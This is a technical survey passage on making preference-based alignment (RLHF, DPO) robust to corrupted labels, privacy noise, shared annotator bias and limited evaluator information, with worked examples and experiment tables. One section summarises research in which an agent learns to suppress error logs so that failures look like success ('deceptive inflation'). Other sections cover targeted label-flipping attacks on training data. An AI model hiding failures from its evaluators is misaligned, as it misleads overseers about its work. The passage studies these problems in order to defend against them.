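The table shows the two parts separately for the case without privacy noise, leaving out constants and logarithms. As before, d is the number of features, κ is the relative condition number for the comparison policy, κ_Π is its largest value over the policy class, and B is an upper bound on the length of the parameter vector. The last row is for Square-χPO, a method described below.

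| Analysis | Corruption | Shrinks with n | Remains | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, RLHF, linear reward | Adversary, labels and features | — | Proportional to α^(1/4) | Comparison policy |
| Mandal and colleagues, RLHF, linear reward | Adversary, labels and features | — | About √d α/(γξ), as corrected | Uniform |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF, linear reward | Adversary, labels | √(dκ) √(d/n)/γ | √(dκ) √α/γ | Comparison policy |
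| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF, linear reward | Adversary, labels | 1/(γξ√n) | α/(γξ) | Uniform |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO, log-linear policy | Adversary, labels | B√κ_Π √(d/n)/γ | B√κ_Π √α/γ | Every policy in the class |
| *Square χPO*, general policy class | Huber, labels | 1/√n (with random flips) | As in offline reinforcement learning, where the best known is √α | Comparison policy |

With 100 features, reward weights of length at most 1 and the best possible coverage (κ = 1 and ξ = 1/100), 1/γ in the RLHF bounds is about 5.1. If 1 per cent of labels are corrupted, the remaining part is also about 5.1 under both kinds of coverage, even before any constants are included. Rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 2, and the bounds rule nothing out. If the adversary controls one label in 10,000, the remaining part drops to about 0.05 with uniform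 coverage and 0.51 without it.

The dependence on √α may be avoidable. Zhou and colleagues note that the known lower bound is only proportional to α, so a better method or a better proof might close the gap. They conjecture that the α/ξ result for uniform coverage is the best possible.

### Limiting the pull of a single label

A different approach assumes that a few labels are badly wrong and the rest are honest. Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own shift u in the log-odds and penalise the size of the shifts, so that most of them stay at zero. If h is the reward model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser, the loss on the pair is

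−log σ(h + u) + τ|u|.

We can solve for u directly. Raising u from zero lowers the first term at the rate σ(−h) and raises the second at the rate τ. So u stays at zero if σ(−h) is at most τ, and otherwise rises until σ(−(h + u)) equals τ. Since σ(−h) is the weight an ordinary label has in training the reward model, this caps that weight at τ. With τ = 0.6, a label that strongly contradicts the model (h = −3) has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.953, while a label on a pair where the model is undecided (h = 0) keeps its weight of 0.5.

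The protection is modest because an ordinary label's weight never exceeds 1, so a cap that leaves undecided pairs alone can reduce its influence by at most half. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the theory bounds only the reward model's error, not that of the policy a developer then trains on it.

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss more drastically. It starts from χPO, the variant of DPO with an added chi-squared penalty, and replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose the model gives a response a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and a corrupted label marks it as the loser. The logarithmic loss is 6.9 and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident, whereas the squared loss is 0.998 and cannot exceed 1. The slope of the loss in h, which measures the label's pull on the model,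 is 0.999 for the logarithmic loss and about 0.002 for the squared loss.

For the same reason, a model that is confidently wrong will also learn very slowly from correct labels. The squared loss is also not convex in h, so training can get stuck.

The resulting method, Square-χPO, needs the data to cover only the comparison policy, and its theory allows general policy classes, including nonlinear ones. If labels flip at random at a known rate, its gap shrinks as 1/√n. According to *Square χPO*, it is the first alignment method with a meaningful guarantee for general policy classes under Huber contamination. That guarantee doesn't extend to an adversary who concentrates on one topic. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, both the squared and the logarithmic loss are lowest when the predicted probability matches the recorded win share. So if the adversary reversed the labels on a topic,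 training with either loss would learn the reversed preferences.

### Privacy noise before or after corruption

A developer who flips labels at a known rate ε to protect privacy can correct for the flips with the robust DPO loss. Zhou and colleagues show that the adversary's part of their bound is larger if the corruption comes after these flips than before them.

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B 80 per cent of the time, and the privacy level is 1, so about 27 per cent of labels flip. If an adversary first changes 10 per cent of all labels from A to B, the share for A drops to 70 per cent. The privacy flips lower it further, to 59.2 per cent. Correcting for the privacy flips brings the estimate back to 70 per cent, but doesn't remove the adversary's shift of 10 percentage points.

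In the reverse order, the privacy flips first lower 0.80 to 0.639. The adversary then subtracts 0.10, leaving 0.539, which the correction raises to 0.584. The same number of corrupted labels has moved the estimate by 0.216, because the correction divides every departure from one half by 1 − 2ε, including the part the adversary caused. With stronger privacy, at level 0.5, the estimate would fall to 0.39 and the majority would reverse.

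When corruption comes second, the theorems have the same factor, 1/(1 − 2ε), in front of √α or α. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove on their own that the order matters for the best possible method. Zhou and colleagues sketch an argument that the factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage. They suspect that without uniform coverage, a better analysis could reduce the factor to its square root.

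They also tested the order with the robust DPO loss on GPT-2-large, using 1,697 invented comparisons between cautious and risky financial advice. They ran each setting with five seeds, and a larger model judged the responses against the starting model's.

| Privacy level | Corrupted | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, privacy noise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 69.6% (SD 5.1) | 65.4% (SD 5.0) |
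| 0.5 | 10% | 64.4% (SD 2.8) | 58.6% (SD 2.6) |

The difference at level 1 is well within the variation between seeds, but it is clearer at level 0.5. Part of the reason the order matters is that more labels end up wrong when privacy noise comes first (about 44 per cent instead of 40 at level 0.5), since noise that comes second flips some corrupted labels back to the truth. The experiment is a weak test of the worst case that the theorems describe, because the corrupted labels were chosen at random and not by an adversary.

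### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues try to limit an adversary's influence without working out which labels it changed. Their analysis covers log-linear policies. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's. The difference in implicit reward is then h = β v · (θ − θ_ref), and DPO's loss on the pair is −log σ(h). As we saw with the robust loss, reversing the label adds exactly h to this loss. Since h is linear in θ, reversing the label changes the gradient by

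βv,

whatever the current parameters are.

Flipping a pair can therefore change the summed gradient by at most the length of this vector, s = β‖v‖. A developer can calculate this score for every pair before training. Flipping a label only changes the sign of v, so an adversary cannot alter the score that way. Yang and colleagues assume that the adversary changed at most K of N labels. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight the higher they score.

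To bound the damage, let δ be the highest score among the pairs that remain and S the total score of the removed pairs. The gradient on the trimmed, attacked data differs from the gradient on the full, clean data for three reasons:

- Up to K flipped pairs may survive among the N − K that remain. They change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K).
- The removed pairs no longer contribute, which changes it by at most S/N.
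- Each remaining pair now has a weight of 1/(N − K) instead of 1/N, which changes it by at most Kδ/N.

Let Δ be the sum of these limits. Two runs of gradient descent start from the same point, one on the clean data and one on the trimmed, attacked data. If the attacked loss has curvature of at least μ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − ημ and adds at most ηΔ. The distance therefore never exceeds Δ/μ, however long training lasts.

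For DPO, μ = β²cλ_min. Here c is the smallest value of σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) during training, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ. To keep c above zero, the theorem assumes that training stays within a distance R of the reference parameters.

### What the bound is worth

Take N = 10,000, K = 100, β = 0.1, c = 0.25 and λ_min = 0.001. If feature vectors have length at most 1, then v has length at most 2 and no score exceeds 0.2. In the worst case, every pair has that score, so δ = 0.2 and S = 20. Then

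Δ = 100 × 0.2/9,900 + 20/10,000 + 100 × 0.2/10,000 ≈ 0.00602,

μ = 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.0000025,

and Δ/μ is about 2,400.

The bound allows the difference in implicit reward between two responses to change by up to 480. A difference of 5 means that people prefer one response more than 99 per cent of the time, so the bound is too loose to rule out any change of interest. It is this loose even with c set to 0.25, its largest and most favourable value. The cause is a small λ_min, which means that some combination of features hardly varies between the compared responses. Even a tiny change in the gradient could eventually move the parameters a long way in that direction.

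The bound doesn't favour trimming either. Without trimming, 100 flips change the average gradient by at most S/N = 0.002, and the same argument gives a limit of 800. The limit on the gradient error is never lower with trimming, because S/N is one of the three terms in Δ. Suppose instead that 100 pairs have a score of 0.2 and all the others 0.02. Trimming then reduces the largest change the flips can make to the average gradient from 0.002 to 0.0002, but the allowance for discarding unflipped labels brings Δ to 0.0024, above the limit without trimming. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods.

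Curvature is easier to improve. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² raises it to μ + λ, but it also pulls the solution away from the clean one, by an amount that the analysis covers with an extra λR. The bound becomes

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ).

With λ = 0.001 and R = 20, this is about 26, down from 2,400. The formula is a weighted average of Δ/μ and R, so it always lies between 2,400 and 20. But the clean run is assumed to stay within 20 of the reference parameters, so a developer who ignored the data and kept the reference policy would have a better guarantee, of at most 20.

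The penalty makes training more stable. Compared with running the same penalised method on clean labels, flipping 100 labels can move the parameters by at most 0.00202/0.0010025, or about 2.0, and change any difference in implicit reward by at most 0.4. These bounds are about half those given by the earlier argument, which replaced one example at a time. An adversary has little control over the result, but the result may be far from what unpenalised training on clean labels would have produced.

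### Experiments with 30 per cent of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset drawn from Reddit. They trained a log-linear policy rather than a language model. The policy chooses among 100 candidate responses per prompt, using 384 features that a small, frozen text model computes. The table gives the average KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data, so zero means that the corruption and the defence together had no effect. This divergence does not measure response quality.

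In each attack, 48,000 labels were wrong. The "highest-impact" attack flips the labels of the pairs with the highest scores. The "targeted" attack flips labels to push the policy in the opposite direction from clean training. "Penalty" means the quadratic penalty with λ = 0.001. WDPO and KLDPO are variants of DPO meant for cases where preferences after training differ from those in the training data.

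| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
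| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

With plain DPO, targeted flips moved the policy about seven times as far as the same number of random flips. Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. With an assumed flip rate of 0.3, its correction multiplies each flip's effect on the gradient by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Random flips largely cancel out once the loss is corrected, but targeted flips all push the policy in the same direction. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that this can backfire once the model has started to fit the attacked labels, because the unaltered labels then have the higher loss.

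Trim-K did very well against the highest-impact attack, but that attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding 30 per cent of the data, and it is the same when the labels are clean. Against the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs, along with 27,768 unflipped ones. About a quarter of the remaining labels were wrong, and the policy ended up further from the one trained on clean labels than it did without trimming.

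Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the penalty, which reduced DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced it by a further 9 per cent. The choice of pairs mattered, since removing the same number at random gave a worse result in all ten trials. With random flips or clean labels, removing pairs at random was slightly better than trimming.

Every run started from reference parameters that Yang and colleagues had already fitted to preferences in the same training set. The distance between these parameters and the clean solution was about 20.2. After the targeted attack, the distance was 30.7 for DPO, 32.3 for Trim-K and 21.2 for Trim-K with the penalty, so even the best of the three ended slightly further from the clean solution than it began. The penalty seems to have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The same may be true of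 WDPO, which had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack. Near the reference parameters, WDPO's penalty is about ten times as strong as the quadratic one.

### Smaller attacks and an unknown budget

An attacker who controls 30 per cent of the labels is an extreme case, and Yang and colleagues call it a stress test. They also ran smaller targeted attacks on three datasets with 6,000 training comparisons each, using three seeds. These are the divergences from the clean policy, now measured over only two responses per prompt, so they are not comparable with the previous table:

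| Labels flipped | Stanford: DPO / Trim-K with penalty | HH-RLHF: DPO / Trim-K with penalty | UltraFeedback: DPO / Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

At 5 per cent, the defence did more harm than the attack. It gave a net benefit on all three datasets only at 20 per cent or more. But these averages cover all prompts, so they could hide serious damage on a narrow topic like the medical one.

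A developer also has to guess K. The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the true number of flips, and a larger K discards more honest data. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty stayed closer to the clean policy than DPO did for every guess from 0 to 32 per cent. Without the penalty, trimming generally increased the divergence from the clean policy, which on HH-RLHF rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32 per cent. Yang and colleagues also chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a developer under attack would not have. Even then, fewer than half of the chosen values were as large as the true number of flips.

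The method is also harder to justify for a neural network. Flipping a label changes the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and this difference varies as the parameters change. A pair that seems to have little influence before training may therefore become influential later. The loss is also no longer convex, so nothing guarantees that the clean and attacked runs stay close.

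## What if the errors in feedback all lean the same way?

Suppose every annotator likes bullet points slightly more than the developer wants them to. Let f(y) be 1 if a response has bullet points and 0 otherwise. The annotators choose as though the reward were r(y) + b f(y), where r is the true reward and b is an unintended bonus. Their labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly with this reward. People who had good reason to give bullet points a bonus of b would produce labels in the same proportions, so the developer cannot tell the two groups apart from their labels, however many comparisons they make.

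Random label flips leave detectable signs, such as a limit on how one-sided the labels for any pair can be. Independent biases tend to cancel when labels are pooled. If each of 100 annotators had their own bonus for bullet points, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bonus in the pooled labels would typically be about 0.05. But if all 100 shared a bonus of 0.5, the pooled bonus would still be 0.5.

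A bonus of 0.5 is hard to notice in the labels. Between two equally good responses, the one with bullet points wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. The RLHF policy, however, is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(b f(y)/β),

and the last factor is about 148 for b = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If a tenth of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have bullet points and all are equally good, 94 per cent of the trained policy's responses will have them.

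Dividing by β also magnifies small random errors, but those mostly matter when responses are nearly tied. A shared bias can make the policy favour a clearly worse response. Suppose the response with bullet points is worse by 0.4, and the reference policy gives it and the plain response equal probability. The correct policy would choose it 1.8 per cent of the time, but the biased one would do so 73 per cent of the time.

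Statistically removing the effect of bullet points from the reward would also remove the reward for any real benefit to readers. To separate that benefit from the annotators' bias, the developer needs other evidence, such as a test of how well people understand answers with and without bullet points, or a model of the annotators' errors.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When evaluators make the same error, a common reason is that they all lack the same information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who judge an AI agent from a log of its work. In their main example, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics processors. The agent can add an instruction to the command to suppress error messages.

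Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation is worth another 10. A visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 5 + r, because people dislike being misled. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. If the evaluator assigns probability h to a hidden failure, they value that log at 1 − h(5 + r), whichever of the two happened.

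The table shows two cases with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator is fairly trusting (h = 0.5). In the second, it installs successfully a tenth of the time and the evaluator is suspicious (h = 0.9).

| What the agent does after the drivers | Trusting: true return | Trusting: apparent return | Suspicious: true return | Suspicious: apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
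| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Standard RLHF maximises the apparent return. With the trusting evaluator, this teaches the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop, but the evaluator would see the silent log as a cover-up. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing, which they call overjustification.

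A visible failure lowers the evaluator's opinion by 5 and a silent one lowers it by h(5 + r), so hiding errors gets a better evaluation whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), or 5/6 here. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hid its errors would set h to 1 and would no longer overrate hiding. More generally, the problem disappears if evaluators know the agent's policy exactly and reason perfectly about its consequences, a condition Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

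They prove that these are the only two ways to fail when each outcome always produces the same log. The apparent return equals the true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If RLHF selects a policy with a lower true return than the best policy, the selected policy must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. A larger overestimate is deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate combined with a lower true return is overjustification. The same argument applies to DPO, because its implicit reward comes from the same judgements.

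### When can the developer recover the true return?

Suppose the developer knows exactly what evaluators believe when they see each log. Each judgement then reveals the average return over the events that the evaluator considers possible. Lang and colleagues write the beliefs as a matrix B, with one row per log and one column per sequence of events, so that the evaluator's valuations are BG, where G is the true return. The comparisons determine G up to a constant if and only if

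ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Here ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs, and im Γ contains the returns obtainable by adding up rewards for individual states. The developer cannot rule out any nonzero change that belongs to both sets.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the labels determine only their average reward, which is 10. Rewards of −10 for success with error messages showing and 30 for success with them suppressed fit the labels just as well. A policy trained on those rewards would suppress error messages even though the developer modelled the evaluator correctly.

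Another of their examples passes the test. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so the evaluator cannot distinguish it from stopping after Python. But the developer can work out the value of stopping from unambiguous logs, because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state. The developer can then use the evaluator's opinion of the ambiguous log to work out the value of a successful installation, provided the developer knows how likely the evaluator thought each possibility was.

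If the return is recoverable, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to proportionally small errors in the inferred return, though the constant of proportionality can be large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. Lang and colleagues also simulated these two toy problems with the evaluator's beliefs known exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the return was still ambiguous there in theory.

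### Modelling what evaluators believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or contains a security vulnerability, since nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events in a complex task. An evaluator's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they value it.

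Suppose an evaluator values a working program at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. Program X works but has a vulnerability, which they miss, so they score it 2. If they never recognise a vulnerability in any program, their scores contain no information about how much they dislike one, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit the scores equally well. Now suppose they spot a vulnerability in program Y, which also works, and score it −3. That score implies that a vulnerability is worth −5, so a developer who knows that X has one can correct its score from 2 to −3. A standard reward model would instead learn that well-hidden vulnerabilities are acceptable.

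The general condition is that the true features of every possible response are a linear combination of the feature lists evaluators believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore be wrong about many responses, as long as they recognise each important feature often enough in others for its value to be inferred.

This theory assumes that the developer knows which features each response has and which ones the evaluator perceived, but for hard tasks, working this out is much of the original problem. Lang and Forré relax the assumption by proving that a richer model of the evaluator's beliefs also works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they do not test the idea.

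Evaluators may also misjudge what the agent will be able to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only for a good driver. Suppose that in a similar choice, a risky action either gains or loses 1, and the safe action is worth 0. An annotator who expects the trained agent to succeed 90 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and recommends it. If the agent succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2.

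Dandekar and colleagues define an annotator's ideal belief about an agent's capabilities as the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training on those comparisons could produce. In their simulations, assuming that the agent would act optimally was often a mistake. In a study with people, priming participants about an agent's capabilities caused a statistically significant change in their preferences. A developer who gives every annotator the same misleading introduction could therefore create a shared bias.

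Another approach is to reduce the uncertainty instead of modelling it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people to judge outcomes they have already experienced, because such judgements are less uncertain and harder to influence than predictions. In the CUDA example, the evaluator would try to run a program that needs CUDA before giving feedback. This helps only with consequences that appear before the evaluator has to answer.

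### What one reward model learned

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) looked for systematic errors in an openly available reward model with 435 million parameters. They compared it with an earlier version that had not been trained on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended targets, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward with the others held constant.

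Training on HH-RLHF raised the estimated effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. If all of that 0.81 were an unintended bonus, exact optimisation at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of an eloquent response by about 3,300. Some of the bonus may be deserved, though, because eloquent answers can be easier to understand, and the regression cannot separate out that part. Rewriting texts gives more direct evidence. Revel and colleagues found that a more positive tone often worsened the reward model's disagreement with the human preferences.

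After training, the reward model still scored the response that people had rejected higher in 26 per cent of pairs, down from 43 per cent before training. In 8 per cent of pairs, it agreed with the human label before training but not after. These disagreements are weak evidence of bias. Annotators in Gao and colleagues' simulations chose the lower-scoring chat response about as often, because the two responses often had similar rewards. GPT-4 Turbo also agreed with the human label in only 34 per cent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model disagreed with it, compared with 86 per cent of those where both agreed. Many of the disputed labels may therefore be mistakes, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias.

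### A reward that is mostly right

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is some irrelevant quality that the preference data reward, and α measures how well the reward matches its purpose. (Gans writes λ for β.) In his example α is 0.6, and there are three responses:

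| Response | Reference probability | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability, so a developer who checked it on ordinary outputs would probably be satisfied. But the highest reward belongs to the worst response. Here is what happens as the KL penalty gets weaker:

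| β | Probability of response 1 | Probability of response 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.022 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.038 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.911 | 0.061 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.690 | 0.555 |

Training helps at first because it shifts probability from response 2 to response 1. Once response 2 has almost disappeared, the remaining shift is between responses 1 and 3, whose rewards differ by only 0.02, and response 3 eventually dominates. Training does more harm than good when β is below about 0.008.

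Gans also derives how the spurious part changes the overall distribution of acceptability. Training multiplies the share of responses with acceptability q by a factor proportional to

exp(αq/β) × E[exp((1 − α)s/β) | q],

where the average is over the reference policy's responses with that acceptability. If s is independent of q, the second factor is the same for every q, and average acceptability rises just as it would with an accurate reward and a penalty of β/α. The harm comes when high values of s are concentrated among bad responses. Because of the exponential, even a few extreme cases can dominate the average when β is small.

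Labelling new responses, which can correct errors due to missing data, does not help if the annotators themselves like the spurious quality.

Gans recommends a larger β when the reward may be wrong. He also argues for leaving the generator unchanged where possible and selecting among its outputs afterwards, so that a developer can change the selection rule without retraining. But selecting with the same faulty reward has the same weakness. In his example, choosing the best of 100 samples would return response 3 about 87 per cent of the time, because that is how often it appears at least once among 100 samples.

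### Can a model outgrow its supervisor's mistakes?

A model trained on flawed labels does not always reproduce the flaws. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model learns from the labels of a weaker supervisor and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. This can happen when copying the supervisor's mistakes would make the capable model get other things wrong too.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) express this as an expansion condition in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In a simplified version, each question has two possible answers, and the supervisor mislabels a share α of the questions. The student always gives the same answer to neighbouring questions, such as rephrasings of each other. Expansion means that any set of mislabelled questions has a larger set of correctly labelled neighbours.

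If the student copies the mistakes on a share u of the questions, it must also be wrong on those questions' correctly labelled neighbours, which make up a share larger than u. Its answers then differ from the labels on more than (α − u) + u = α of the questions. A student that answered everything correctly would differ on exactly α. So, provided the student is capable of answering everything correctly, the version that fits the labels best copies none of the mistakes.

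Suppose a supervisor labels 100 questions, each phrased ten different ways, and gets 70 per cent of the 1,000 labels right. If the supervisor mislabels three phrasings of every question, a student that follows the majority label for each question gets everything right. If the supervisor instead mislabels all ten phrasings of 30 questions, the student learns those mistakes and is also right only 70 per cent of the time. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, those 30 questions have no correct labels to outweigh the errors.

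Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the improvement to the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Let w be the supervisor's labels, p the truth and s the student's best fit to w. If the functions the student can learn form a convex set that contains p, then

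error of s ≤ error of w − misfit.

To see why, suppose we move a short way from s towards p. We stay inside the set because it is convex, and no function in the set is closer to w than s is. The angle at s between the directions to w and p is therefore at least a right angle, so the squared distance from w to p is at least the sum of the squared distances from s to w and from s to p. If the set is a linear space, the angle is exactly a right angle and the gain equals the misfit.

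Suppose the true score of a response is its quality, and the supervisor's score is quality plus half its length. Quality and length each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.25. A student that can use only quality learns 1.3 times quality, which has an error of 0.09 and a misfit to the supervisor's score of 0.16. A student that can also use length copies the supervisor exactly, so its misfit is zero and its error is 0.25. The more flexible student has the larger error because it can represent the supervisor's bias.

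A large misfit does not prove that a student has improved, because the student may be unable to learn the true scores. In this example, a student that can only give every response the same score has a misfit of 1.85, but its error is 1, four times the supervisor's. The functions a neural network can represent also do not form a convex set, although the theorem still applies when only a final linear layer is trained on a fixed network.

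*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a broad family of losses that covers classification. It also weakens the convexity requirement by letting the student combine the predictions of several strong models. This adds an error that vanishes as the number of models grows.

For a Bradley–Terry reward model that is linear in fixed features, an exact version follows from the fitting equations. Let w, s and p now be the preference probabilities in the biased labels, the fitted model and the truth. With unlimited labels, and if the model can represent the truth,

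average KL(s ‖ p) = average KL(w ‖ p) − average KL(w ‖ s).

The last term is the misfit. If bullet points are one of the model's features, the model can fit the annotators' bonus for them perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the whole bias remains. Removing that feature creates a misfit, but this reduces the error only if bullet points have no real value. Even then, some of the bias remains if the other features can predict which responses have bullet points.

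## Can one training objective protect against several of these failures?

Most of the remedies so far each address one fault. AuxDPO compensates for a limited policy class, the robust DPO loss for random label flips, and trimming for a few badly placed labels. Developers seldom know which faults a dataset has, and the wrong remedy can do harm, as robust DPO did under targeted flips. Two methods from statistics are more general. Doubly robust estimation combines two models so that the answer is right if either model is right. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst dataset within a set distance of the observed one.

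### Two chances to be right

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the quantity that IPO also maximises. This is V, the probability that a response from the policy π beats one from μ, the distribution that supplied the compared responses. (They call μ the reference policy.)

The direct estimate uses a preference model ĝ(y, y′), which predicts the probability that y beats y′:

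V_direct = average of ĝ(y, y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from the recorded responses.

The importance-weighted estimate uses the labels instead. The recorded responses came from μ and not from π, so each one counts in proportion to w(y) = π(y)/μ̂(y), where μ̂ is the developer's estimate of μ:

V_weighted = ½ × average of w(y_w).

This needs no preference model, but it is inaccurate if μ̂ is inaccurate. That can easily happen when the responses came from several models or from one the developer cannot access.

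The augmented estimate starts from the direct one and uses the weighted labels to correct it:

V_aug = V_direct + ½ × average of [w(y_w) − w(y_l)] × [1 − ĝ(y_w, y_l)].

To see why it works, let g be the true preference probability, and suppose that ĝ(y, y′) and ĝ(y′, y) add up to 1. For a given pair, y wins with probability g and y′ with probability 1 − g, so the product of brackets averages

[w(y) − w(y′)] × [g(y, y′) − ĝ(y, y′)].

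If the preference model is right, the correction is zero whatever the weights are, and the direct estimate is already correct. If μ̂ is right, the weights turn an average over μ into an average over π. Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both brackets, so the two weights contribute equally. The correction is then V − V_direct, and adding it to V_direct gives V.

If both are wrong, the remaining error is the average of

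[w(y) − π(y)/μ(y)] × [g(y, y′) − ĝ(y, y′)],

with y and y′ drawn independently from μ. Two small errors therefore leave a much smaller one. (The paper says that setting ĝ to zero recovers the importance-weighted estimate, but the two predictions for a pair then no longer add up to 1, and its formula comes out ½ too low on average.) The idea comes from research on missing data and causal inference, where a model of who receives a treatment is combined with a model of how patients fare.

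For example, suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, μ gives each response half the time, and π always answers A. The true V is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. With unlimited data, the estimates are:

| ĝ(A, B), true value 0.8 | μ̂(A), true value 0.5 | Direct | Importance-weighted | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
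| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.650 | 0.406 | 0.650 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.406 | 0.613 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 1.625 | 0.800 |

In the last row, the augmented estimate is further from the truth than the direct one. Underestimating how often A appears makes A's weight too large, so the correction overshoots.

### The cost of large weights

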